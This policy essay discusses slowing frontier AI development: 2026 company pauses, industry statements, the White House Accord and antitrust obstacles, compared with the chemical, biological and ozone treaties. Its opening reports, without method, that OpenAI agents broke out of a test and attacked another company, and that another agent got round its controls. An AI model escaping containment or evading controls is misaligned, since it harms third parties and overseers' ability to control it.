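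That summer, two companies paused some work on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and attacked another company, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause training. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that the company slowed its development more broadly and stopped work on Astra, its next model. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. It started its largest planned training run on 28 August and began to release Astra on 3 September. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, OpenAI stopped most work on its strongest models after another agent got round its controls, and it shelved a release planned for October.

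According to the payoff table, no company would pause alone, so these pauses need an explanation. Most were short, and they followed faults in the companies' own systems that the companies had commercial reasons to repair. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because customers will not buy a dangerous product. He is probably right about faults that customers can see, but a company has less reason to stop for months over a danger that would mostly affect people who are not its customers.

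### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including some senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country could slow down alone, and asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, though they did not ask for a pause. Information Age's *Superhuman AI agents are actively stealing your data* quotes their reason for the request, that society may need "the option to buy time".

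The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted some way to know that their rivals would hold back too. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement within a day or so, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The endorsement required little of them, since the statement did not commit any company to slow down.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies must now slow how fast they improve their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). He had earlier dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI, partly because authoritarian countries would keep going. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

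Amodei proposed starting with outside evaluators, who would work inside each company with much the same access as employees and could check whether it followed the training and safety practices it claimed. Holland & Knight note that he compared them to the supervisors whom American regulators station in large banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. These limits might apply to the computing power used in training, the way companies run their training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones that included inspections. Amodei did not want China to overtake the United States in the meantime, so he also supported restrictions on the chips it could buy.

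Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the full plan. Zuckerberg did not support the call, saying that declining to build better cars was quite different from declining to sell faster ones until they were safe.

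The developers' replies match their incentives fairly closely. Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to admit evaluators, since a company can do this without falling behind. A company that limits its training falls behind unless others do the same, and no developer offered such a limit.

In November, Anthropic committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. Amodei called this an experiment and a small first step. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) finds it hopelessly inadequate, and its arithmetic is hard to dispute. Häggström supposes, for the sake of argument, that AI takes off and passes through six more generations of models, in which case the waiting periods would add 12 weeks in total. Anthropic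 is also free to keep training and selling other models while it waits. The commitment does at least give the embedded evaluators something definite to check.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the results. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

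The accord does not limit how fast anyone may train a model. As Kumari explains in *US AI accord*, it also leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not prescribe a common testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such assessments, so she has an interest in the answer, but a treaty partner would have to ask the same question.

The signatories have kept meeting. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and representatives of all six companies set dates on 3 December. The companies are to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for internal controls, and will aim for their board committees to have met. It is too early to know whether they will meet these dates. Good audits could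 make each company more confident that the others are behaving responsibly, but they would not show whether a rival had slowed down, because none of the companies has promised to.

### Which agreements break antitrust law

American companies that agreed on a real slowdown might also be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without requiring proof of their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

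The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could see an agreement between AI companies to pace development as a limit on output. If it did, the companies probably could not defend the agreement by citing safety. In 1978, an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had barred its members from competing on price because low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Court rejected the argument and treated the ban as a restraint of trade.

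Much safety work carries less antitrust risk. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares it to sharing information about cyberattacks, which the federal antitrust agencies approved in a joint statement in 2014. That statement covered technical facts, such as the signs of an attack, but not plans about prices or output.

| What the companies do | Antitrust risk | Assessment from |
|---|---|---|
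| One company slows its own work | Low, since it has no agreement with a rival | Mondaq |
| Each company admits outside evaluators | Low, since rivals need not coordinate | Holland & Knight |
| They share technical facts about attacks, faults and defences | Low if they leave out commercial plans | Mondaq |
| They test models jointly or set common safety standards | Depends on the terms | Mondaq |
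| They agree on release dates, computing limits or the pace of progress | High | Holland & Knight |

The last row of the table shows the restraint that would matter most to a treaty partner. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had raised the same problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the antitrust risk is. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the companies created a legal problem for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety procedures that slowed releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, formerly of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run, and that the law protects restraints that are a necessary part of a legitimate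 joint project. His argument seems stronger for a short delay tied to a particular test than for a general cap on progress.

Companies that set common safety standards can also end up agreeing not to exceed them. The European Commission fined car makers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts about $1 billion for agreeing not to do better than the law required. AI companies that adopted a joint minimum would have to leave each other free to exceed it.

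US officials have shown little interest in an antitrust exemption for AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought companies could do safety work under existing law, but offered to meet any company with a specific concern. Even OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. Those talks had been going on for weeks, and according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*, they included plans for an industry standards body.

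Lehane and Amodei were partly talking about different things. Three companies may well be free to discuss safety without a waiver but still need one to agree to limit their training. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for the broader protection, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

The antitrust agencies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing guidance. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and aicentral found no replacement by the summer of 2026. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to unnamed experts, most of whom opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that shut out competitors. Guidance would not fully protect developers, because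 it does not bind courts, and private plaintiffs and state governments can bring their own antitrust cases.

### Legal protection for a joint slowdown

The Defense Production Act already gives competitors one way to cooperate. Section 708 lets the President sponsor "voluntary agreements" between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Michael Cadenazzi, a Pentagon official, said that such agreements let companies "essentially collude" (quoted in Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

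The U.S. Code sets a demanding procedure for such agreements between companies. The President, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or its preparedness programmes. Companies then draft the agreement at meetings that a government official chairs and the antitrust agencies attend. The government must announce each meeting at least seven days ahead and keep a full transcript. Before the agreement takes effect, the official in charge must certify that it is necessary, and the Attorney General must find that nothing less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement lasts five years unless the government renews it, and the government can end it at any time.

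To use the defence, a company that is sued must show that it followed the rules and stayed within the agreement, and that the government actively supervised the work. It loses the defence if it acted to break antitrust law. Until 1975, Section 708 instead let the President grant full immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The service also doubts that the present defence covers claims under state consumer protection laws.

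So far the Trump administration has used the section to increase production. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes one programme for munitions makers and another that lets nuclear fuel companies plan new capacity together. Using the section to slow AI development would serve the opposite purpose. The text requires only that an agreement help provide for the national defence, so a president could argue that preventing dangerous AI qualifies. Nobody can be sure a court would accept this argument, because no published decision has interpreted the section's antitrust defence.

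An agreement under section 708 might suit a treaty partner better than a private understanding between companies, because the companies would have to keep records and open them to the American government, and much of the paperwork would be public. But a later president could cancel the agreement, and the companies could leave it, since it is voluntary. Section 708 also gives companies no defence under competition law outside the United States.

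Congress could pass a new exemption for AI safety agreements or extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law ensures that qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies are judged under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages they face, but Holland & Knight think it would only partly protect a pacing agreement. Congress could also set the limit itself. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes four ways developers could pause, which are under public pressure, by agreement with one another, on the findings of a shared auditor, or because the law requires it. A legal requirement largely avoids the antitrust problem because each company obeys the government instead of bargaining with its competitors. It also provides the penalty that changes the choice in the payoff table.

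### How competition can help

Competition gives companies a reason to want such a law. In the table, if both companies obey, neither incurs the penalty and each ends up with 3 points instead of 1. A company that wants to be careful but fears that a rival will undercut it can therefore gain from a rule that binds them both. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding rules on frontier models months before he called for a slowdown. The managers of a single state programme would have no domestic rival, so a limit on their work would not give them this protection.

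The small number of companies also makes joint restraint easier. The Trump administration can invite every leading American developer to one meeting, and did so in December. By contrast, nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1946 one state's refusal was enough to defeat the American plan. But the December meeting included no Chinese developer, and American companies will accept a strict limit more readily if they believe Chinese companies face one too.

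The industry may not stay at five companies. If newcomers can catch up, the number of companies grows and the agreement weakens. If the rules keep newcomers out, the government has fewer companies to watch, but the established ones get the protection from competition that Ferguson suspects they want. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected in September to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

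Rivals can also help catch companies that break an agreed limit. A company that keeps to the limit loses money when another breaks it, so it has a reason to report any violation it learns about from customers, suppliers or new recruits. The Manhattan Project had no domestic competitor with a motive to expose it, and its security officers worked to stop employees from talking. A foreign government would still want its own inspectors, but it could expect more leaks from five competing companies than from one secret programme.

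## When industry supports a treaty and when it blocks one

A company can affect an arms control treaty long before the treaty limits what it does. Diplomats seldom know how a factory works, so they ask the people who run factories which rules an inspector could check. Companies later bear much of the burden of those rules, which take up staff time, interrupt production and create a risk that a visitor will steal trade secrets. They can also lobby the politicians who decide on ratification. The United States can join a treaty only if two thirds of the senators voting approve it, so 34 opponents can keep the country out if all 100 senators vote.

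American chemical companies helped to shape the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied for it. American drug companies resisted the inspections in a similar proposed agreement on biological weapons, which the US government rejected in 2001. DuPont spent a decade opposing limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, and then supported a treaty to cut them. All these companies were private, had shareholders and sold abroad, so private ownership alone cannot explain why they behaved differently.

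### How chemical companies came to support a ban

The American chemical industry at first opposed limits on chemical weapons. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, some companies that had made poison gas in the First World War successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned its use. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 1975. By then, chemical companies had learned from public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange in Vietnam how badly military work could damage their reputation.

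In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began to support talks on a complete ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons, all of which would appeal to a self-interested company. The companies no longer made chemical weapons, so a ban would not reduce their sales. They thought they would do better by helping to shape a treaty than by waiting for one they disliked. They also expected good publicity for supporting a ban and very bad publicity for opposing one.

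The association's board formally committed to the treaty in October 1987, and executives from ten large companies began meeting American officials regularly. In September 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries attended a government-industry conference in Canberra. They included representatives of about 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. Trade associations from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe promised to work with governments towards a global ban, and a new industry forum then met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. Will Carpenter of Monsanto, who led the American association's working group, later said the industry had managed "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would be technically sound.

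In June 1991 chemical industry associations asked for more inspection than the draft Chemical Weapons Convention required. The draft rules concentrated on plants, mostly in Western countries, that made certain dual-use chemicals. The associations proposed random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. Any one plant would face only a small chance of a visit, the burden would fall more evenly across countries, and a government would have more trouble hiding weapons production in an ordinary factory. The negotiators widened the rules, but not as far as the companies wanted. American officials liked the proposal at first, but pressed for a narrower definition of the plants covered after realising that it would bring routine inspectors to secret military sites. Some developing countries also wanted a narrower definition, to protect their young chemical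 industries.

The American association's help probably did more to improve the inspection rules than to persuade governments to ban chemical weapons. The association had supported a treaty since 1978, yet governments needed another 14 years to finish one. Moss (2001) concludes in *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* that the critical influence was political change in the Soviet Union, which eased the mistrust that had held up the talks. Iraq's use of gas against Iran also made the ban more urgent.

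### Letting inspectors in without giving secrets away

The companies worried most that inspectors might see confidential business information, such as trade secrets and commercial data. Governments studied the problem through national trial inspections, in which practice teams visited their own country's plants and military bases. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that several of these trials suggested inspectors and hosts solved confidentiality problems fastest when they cooperated. Britain held four trials at military sites and concluded that inspectors could do useful work even where the armed forces stored nuclear weapons.

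In 1989, France proposed that the treaty have a separate annex on confidentiality. Under the draft that Greco examined, information counted as confidential if the government that supplied it said so, or if the head of the inspectorate thought its release could do damage. Inspectors could collect only what they needed, and their duty of secrecy continued after they left the job. After a serious breach, the head of the inspectorate could waive an inspector's immunity so that a court could try the case. A draft classification system had four levels, from information that could be made public to information that could never leave the plant.

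The annex left companies dependent on their governments. It did not mention requests by plant owners for protection, and it exempted the organisation from liability for leaks by its staff. American companies therefore wanted Washington to compensate them for secrets lost through inspectors' abuses, but the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the government would have to accept this liability voluntarily.

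For routine visits, the companies favoured facility agreements, which set out in advance where inspectors may go in a particular plant and what they may examine. Any member state that suspects cheating can request a challenge inspection at any site, so these inspections needed a different method, called managed access. The host must make every reasonable effort to let the inspectors do their work but may protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* (1996). For example, a plant manager might cover a piece of equipment with a sheet and satisfy the inspectors about it in some other way.

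The treaty sorts chemicals into three schedules by the danger they pose and their ordinary uses. The thresholds and notice periods below come from the Office of Technology Assessment, and the American numbers come from Senator Joseph Biden's 1997 estimates.

| Chemicals | Yearly amount a producer must report | Notice of a routine inspection | American sites affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients, with little or no civilian use | 100 grams | 24 hours | 11 |
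| Schedule 2: other important ingredients, with some civilian use | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | Fewer than 35 |
| Schedule 3: ingredients with wide civilian use | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | About 100 |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | Up to 1,800 companies |

The Office of Technology Assessment thought good preparation could keep the risk of industrial espionage under control. Spies had many other ways to steal a process, so inspections might add only slightly to that risk. The office also expected the paperwork to burden small companies more than large ones, and much of the opposition in the Senate came from small companies.

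### The Senate hearing of 15 April 1997

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but four years later the Senate had not approved it. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, thought it dangerous and useless. Two weeks before the treaty was due to take effect, he held a hearing on how it would affect American business. The committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) contains the record.

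Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, brought the Senate a letter supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention from about 40 chemical executives, including those of Dow, DuPont and Monsanto. He said companies had tested the forms and inspection rules and found them manageable. Only about 200 American facilities would have to both report and accept inspections, and most belonged to his members, so the companies that expected the most inspections were asking for ratification.

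Helms had opened the hearing by pointing out that the association spoke for only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000. The publisher Steve Forbes repeated Donald Rumsfeld's argument from a week earlier that large companies have the staff to cope with regulation and may even welcome it as a barrier to smaller rivals. Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned companies, estimated that inspections could cost a firm between $10,000 and $500,000. Wayne Spears, who employed 1,100 people making plastic pipe fittings, did not let even his machine suppliers into his factories. He said he would put off a large expansion because he did not know what he would have to report.

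Some of these fears were mistaken. The oil refiner Ultramar Diamond Shamrock expected to spend up to $500,000 a year on reporting common chemicals such as chlorine and sulphuric acid. Biden answered that a company that only used such chemicals had nothing to report. The treaty's rules also exempted oil refineries and plastics makers from reporting. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department held up the three-page form that more than 90 per cent of the 2,000 reporting sites would complete, mostly by giving an address and a range of production. He expected routine inspections at about 40 commercial sites a year.

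Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Houston company with about 200 employees, had a better objection. He supported the treaty's aim and did not mind the form, but he was worried about inspections. He explained that makers of bulk chemicals such as ethylene can buy their processes from engineering firms or read about them in books, and they compete through large plants, good locations and cheap raw materials. A specialty company like Dixie makes small batches by methods it has developed itself. An inspector who watched one of Dixie's reactors would learn the temperature, pressure, catalyst, ingredients and reaction time, and the company would have no secret left. The large companies' confidence may have come more from having fewer such secrets to protect than from having large legal departments.

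Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, cited evidence from practice inspections at two chemical plants. The teams used an instrument that separates and identifies the compounds in a sample. At one plant, they could detect a batch at least three weeks after production ended. At the other, they identified the product and some details of the process from soil and water collected outside the buildings. Thorough cleaning did not remove every trace from the instrument, so a careful company would have to buy the exposed parts, at about $15,000 per inspection.

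Sterling Chemicals executives took both sides on the treaty. The company's president, Robert Roten, wrote to Helms that the inspectors' access would be unacceptable and that preparing for and managing one inspection would cost at least $200,000. Another Sterling executive, Virgil Waggoner, had signed the association's letter of support the day before. A government that relies on a trade association's endorsement should expect some members to have doubts.

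### The vote and its conditions

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, noted that the resolution carried 28 conditions, which he agreed to implement. The treaty took effect on 29 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, so the United States joined just in time to be an original member.

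Several conditions in the U.S. Senate's resolution (1997) responded to complaints from business. One required the President to certify every year that the limits on Schedule 1 chemicals were not significantly harming chemical, biotechnology and drug companies. Another dealt with inspectors who deliberately leaked an American company's secrets and caused a loss. The head of the inspectorate would have to waive the inspector's immunity, or the United States would withhold half of its yearly contribution until the dispute was settled to the company's satisfaction.

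Another condition, recorded by Vote Smart, prohibited inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States abroad for analysis. This offered some protection against the espionage Bailey feared, though a spy could still smuggle out residue on a handkerchief. It also weakened the evidence inspectors could gather, because no foreign laboratory could check a suspicious trace found in an American plant. Other governments could claim the same privilege for their own plants.

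The chemical companies had another reason to want ratification. The treaty restricted members' trade in some chemicals with countries that stayed out, and Reinsch warned that if the Senate refused to ratify it, America's allies would have to apply those restrictions to American companies. Large exporters therefore stood to lose sales, while Spears, who sold pipe fittings, had much less to lose.

The association's support made it much harder for opponents to claim that the treaty would ruin the chemical industry. They had to rely on companies for which chemicals were a sideline, or on small producers such as Dixie. Nobody can say how many votes the industry won. Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, announced his support only on the day of the vote, after Clinton had given him a written assurance about leaving the treaty if other countries abused it.

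### Why drug companies resisted biological inspections

In 1995 the members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would have given the treaty an inspectorate. By March 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had written a compromise text. Under it, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, some vaccine factories and certain other sites that worked with dangerous organisms. Small teams would have visited randomly selected declared sites for up to two days, with two weeks' notice, and the host would have decided how much they saw. If a member suspected a site of making weapons, it could have asked for a fuller investigation.

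Drug companies did not sell germ weapons, just as chemical companies no longer sold poison gas. The American drug industry's trade association, PhRMA, nevertheless opposed the random visits, though it accepted investigations of specific suspicions. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe or the conditions in which it grows best. A chemical sample can reveal how a company makes its product, but stolen microbes can reproduce, so a thief could use even a few of them to start making the product. The companies also feared that patients might avoid a medicine if the factory that made it was suspected of making weapons.

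The companies doubted that the visits would achieve much in return. The same fermentation tank can grow a vaccine or a weapon, and two weeks is enough time to clean it. Past visits had not reassured them either. Russian officials had visited several Pfizer sites in 1994 under an agreement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and Pfizer disliked the experience.

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that redrafting would not fix it. He argued that it would not detect cheating and would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. The other governments saw little point in an agreement without the United States, and the negotiations ended.

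The drug industry and the American government objected to the same visits, so their influence is hard to separate. The government had its own reasons to object. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a Russian strain of anthrax that might defeat vaccines. Officials described these projects as defensive, but they would not have wanted to explain them to foreign visitors. The new administration was also hostile to several other treaties.

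European drug makers had similar worries about random visits, but their governments were still willing to accept the protocol. The American companies probably mattered most in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration weakened its position on visits partly to satisfy them. By 2001 the protocol had almost no supporters in American business, but the Bush administration would probably have rejected it even if companies had defended it.

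### Why DuPont changed its mind about CFCs

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that the gases would drift upwards and destroy ozone, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, promised to stop if scientists showed that CFCs were a danger to health, but it argued for years that nobody had shown this. In 1980 it helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed further regulation. When new rules began to look unlikely, DuPont cut back its search for replacements because customers would not pay more for something that did the same job.

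Two developments in the mid-1980s changed DuPont's prospects. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and environmental campaigners used a lawsuit to make the American government reconsider its rules. If the United States acted alone, DuPont would face limits that its European rivals did not. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an industry group, endorsed international limits on the growth of CFC production. DuPont did too, and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation gave customers a reason to buy them.

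Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required industrial countries to freeze their use of CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century, and it restricted trade with countries that refused to join. DuPont still resisted a complete phase-out. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the science did not justify one. Less than two weeks later, a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs.

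A popular explanation is that DuPont wanted the treaty because it had patented the replacements, and this is partly true. The original CFC patents had expired long before, so many companies could make the gases and profits were modest. The replacements were harder to make, which favoured large companies with good research laboratories. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could withstand a few difficult years.

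But DuPont had no complete set of replacements ready to sell in 1986. Chemists already knew the molecule that became the main one, HFC-134a, so companies could mostly patent only ways to make and use it, and DuPont's British rival ICI was developing it too. If DuPont had been waiting to profit from a patent, Heckert would have had little reason to argue in March 1988 against a phase-out. The substitutes explain why the company could accept the treaty and hoped to profit from it, but the new science and the threat of American regulation seem to explain the timing better.

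### What a limit on AI would cost the companies

These cases differ most clearly in what the companies would have had to give up. The chemical treaty banned something the chemical industry did not sell. The Montreal Protocol did ban a product DuPont sold, but it was a small part of the company's business, and DuPont expected to sell a replacement. A limit on training more capable AI models would affect the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic needs each new model to keep customers who could otherwise move to a rival. Unlike DuPont, it has no separate line of business to support it through a long pause.

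Whether AI companies support a treaty depends largely on what it limits. A ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, or on using AI to design a new disease, would restrict little that the companies sell. Most of them would probably support it, for much the same reasons that chemical companies did in 1978. They would find it far harder to accept a cap on computing power or a ban on AI systems that design their successors. They might accept such limits if governments let them sell models that had passed an agreed test and kept untested ones off the market. Tested models would then resemble DuPont's replacements, but only if they could pass the test without losing the abilities customers pay for.

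AI companies also have more to fear from inspectors than makers of bulk chemicals did. Like Dixie, they depend on methods they developed themselves, and a model's parameters, like a microbe, can be copied without loss. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, so they do not object to all scrutiny, but they would surely be more reluctant to admit an international team that included employees of a rival government.

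A company's support for a treaty also depends on what it expects to happen without one. DuPont supported international limits when it began to expect American ones. The chemical companies expected a treaty with or without their help, and knew they would lose exports if their countries stayed out. AI companies face much less of this pressure. No AI treaty yet penalises companies from countries that stay out, and until one does, a developer can reasonably hope to avoid both national and international limits by lobbying.

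### AI lobbying and campaign money

The leading AI companies have so far lobbied mainly over whether the US federal government or the states should regulate them. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Amodei argued publicly against the ban and asked for a federal rule requiring developers to disclose how they test their models. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

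In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI had asked the governor to treat a company as compliant if it had already signed a suitable federal agreement or the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed that code the same year, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and Meta refused to sign. The companies divided in roughly the same way a year later over a call for a slowdown by Anthropic's Amodei, when OpenAI's Altman agreed with much of it and Meta's Zuckerberg did not.

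The companies and their leaders have also put large sums into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants a single, light set of national rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million pledged. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety bill. Meta set aside about $65 million for state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

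Ordinary lobbying is cheaper. Meta reported spending more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Much of Meta's spending went to social media and other business issues, so the figures do not measure how much each company cares about AI regulation.

None of this money went into a campaign for or against an AI treaty, because there was no treaty to vote on. The spending shows that the AI industry would be divided over one, unlike the chemical manufacturers, who were largely united. Anthropic might support limits that Meta and Andreessen Horowitz would pay to defeat. Smaller developers might join the opponents for the reason Rumsfeld gave in 1997, that large companies can use regulation as a barrier against small ones. The head of the Federal Trade Commission and Cohere's Aidan Gomez have made similar complaints about the biggest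 AI companies.

A government that wanted an AI treaty could involve companies early enough to improve the inspection rules, as the negotiators in Geneva did. Trial inspections at data centres would show which secrets are at risk, and might answer some of the companies' fears before they take them to senators. The companies would also argue for high thresholds and generous exemptions, as chemical companies did. Negotiators would need their own technical staff to judge whether each request protects a legitimate secret or only sales.

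Ratifying an AI treaty would be difficult even if its rules were good. The chemical industry's main association supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which threatened almost none of the industry's income, yet the US Senate approved it with only seven votes to spare. Opponents of an AI treaty, some of whom already have campaign committees, would need only 34 senators to block it.

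## Secrecy, publication and the sale of access

Senators who vote on a treaty, and the foreign governments that sign it, need to know something about the technology it limits. In 1946 very few people knew the important facts about the atomic bomb. AI companies publish some of their research, sell access to their models and sometimes give models away, but they keep many of their newest methods and models to themselves.

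### What officials did not know about the bomb

The United States kept the bomb secret until August 1945, so hardly anyone had by then thought seriously about how to control it. One exception was the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who in 1944 urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime, and Roosevelt began to suspect that he was a security risk.

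*International Control of Powerful Technology* traces much of the later confusion to General Groves, who had divided the Manhattan Project so that most people knew only their own part. Groves knew far more than his opponents and could win arguments by pointing out their ignorance. In September 1944 the government's two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves expected the Soviet Union to take much longer, partly because he thought it lacked good uranium. Secrecy rules kept those who disagreed from making their case widely, and Truman believed Groves. The first Soviet test came less than five years after Bush and Conant's warning.

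The mistake affected diplomacy, because a president who expects a long monopoly has less reason to trade it away. Secrecy about the number of bombs also misled military planners. In January 1946 they picked 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed they would have 196 bombs, but at the end of that year the United States had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when David Lilienthal told him how few there were. Hiding the number had a purpose, since Stalin would have gained from knowing it.

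Scientists tried to explain that the basic physics of the atomic bomb was already public and that the main difficulty was industrial, but the public argued about an "atomic secret", which many people imagined as a single formula that a spy could steal. In September 1945 about 70 per cent of Americans opposed sharing the secret, even though 90 per cent thought the country could not keep it for long. In February 1946 newspapers reported that Soviet spies were at work in Canada and the United States, a story that Groves may have leaked. Support for international control fell, and even some scientists became more cautious after hearing rumours that a congressional committee would investigate their colleagues at Oak Ridge.

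Soviet leaders had reason to distrust an American offer of joint control, because the United States had concealed its programme from them while they were wartime allies. At the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Truman still avoided telling Stalin clearly about the bomb. But Zaidi and Dafoe say only that secrecy "may have contributed" to the distrust, and they believe several other causes were each enough to make the talks fail. Better information would probably have done more to improve American policy than to change Stalin's mind. They also note that secrecy can help diplomacy by letting leaders make offers that their own public might punish, as it did when Nixon approached China.

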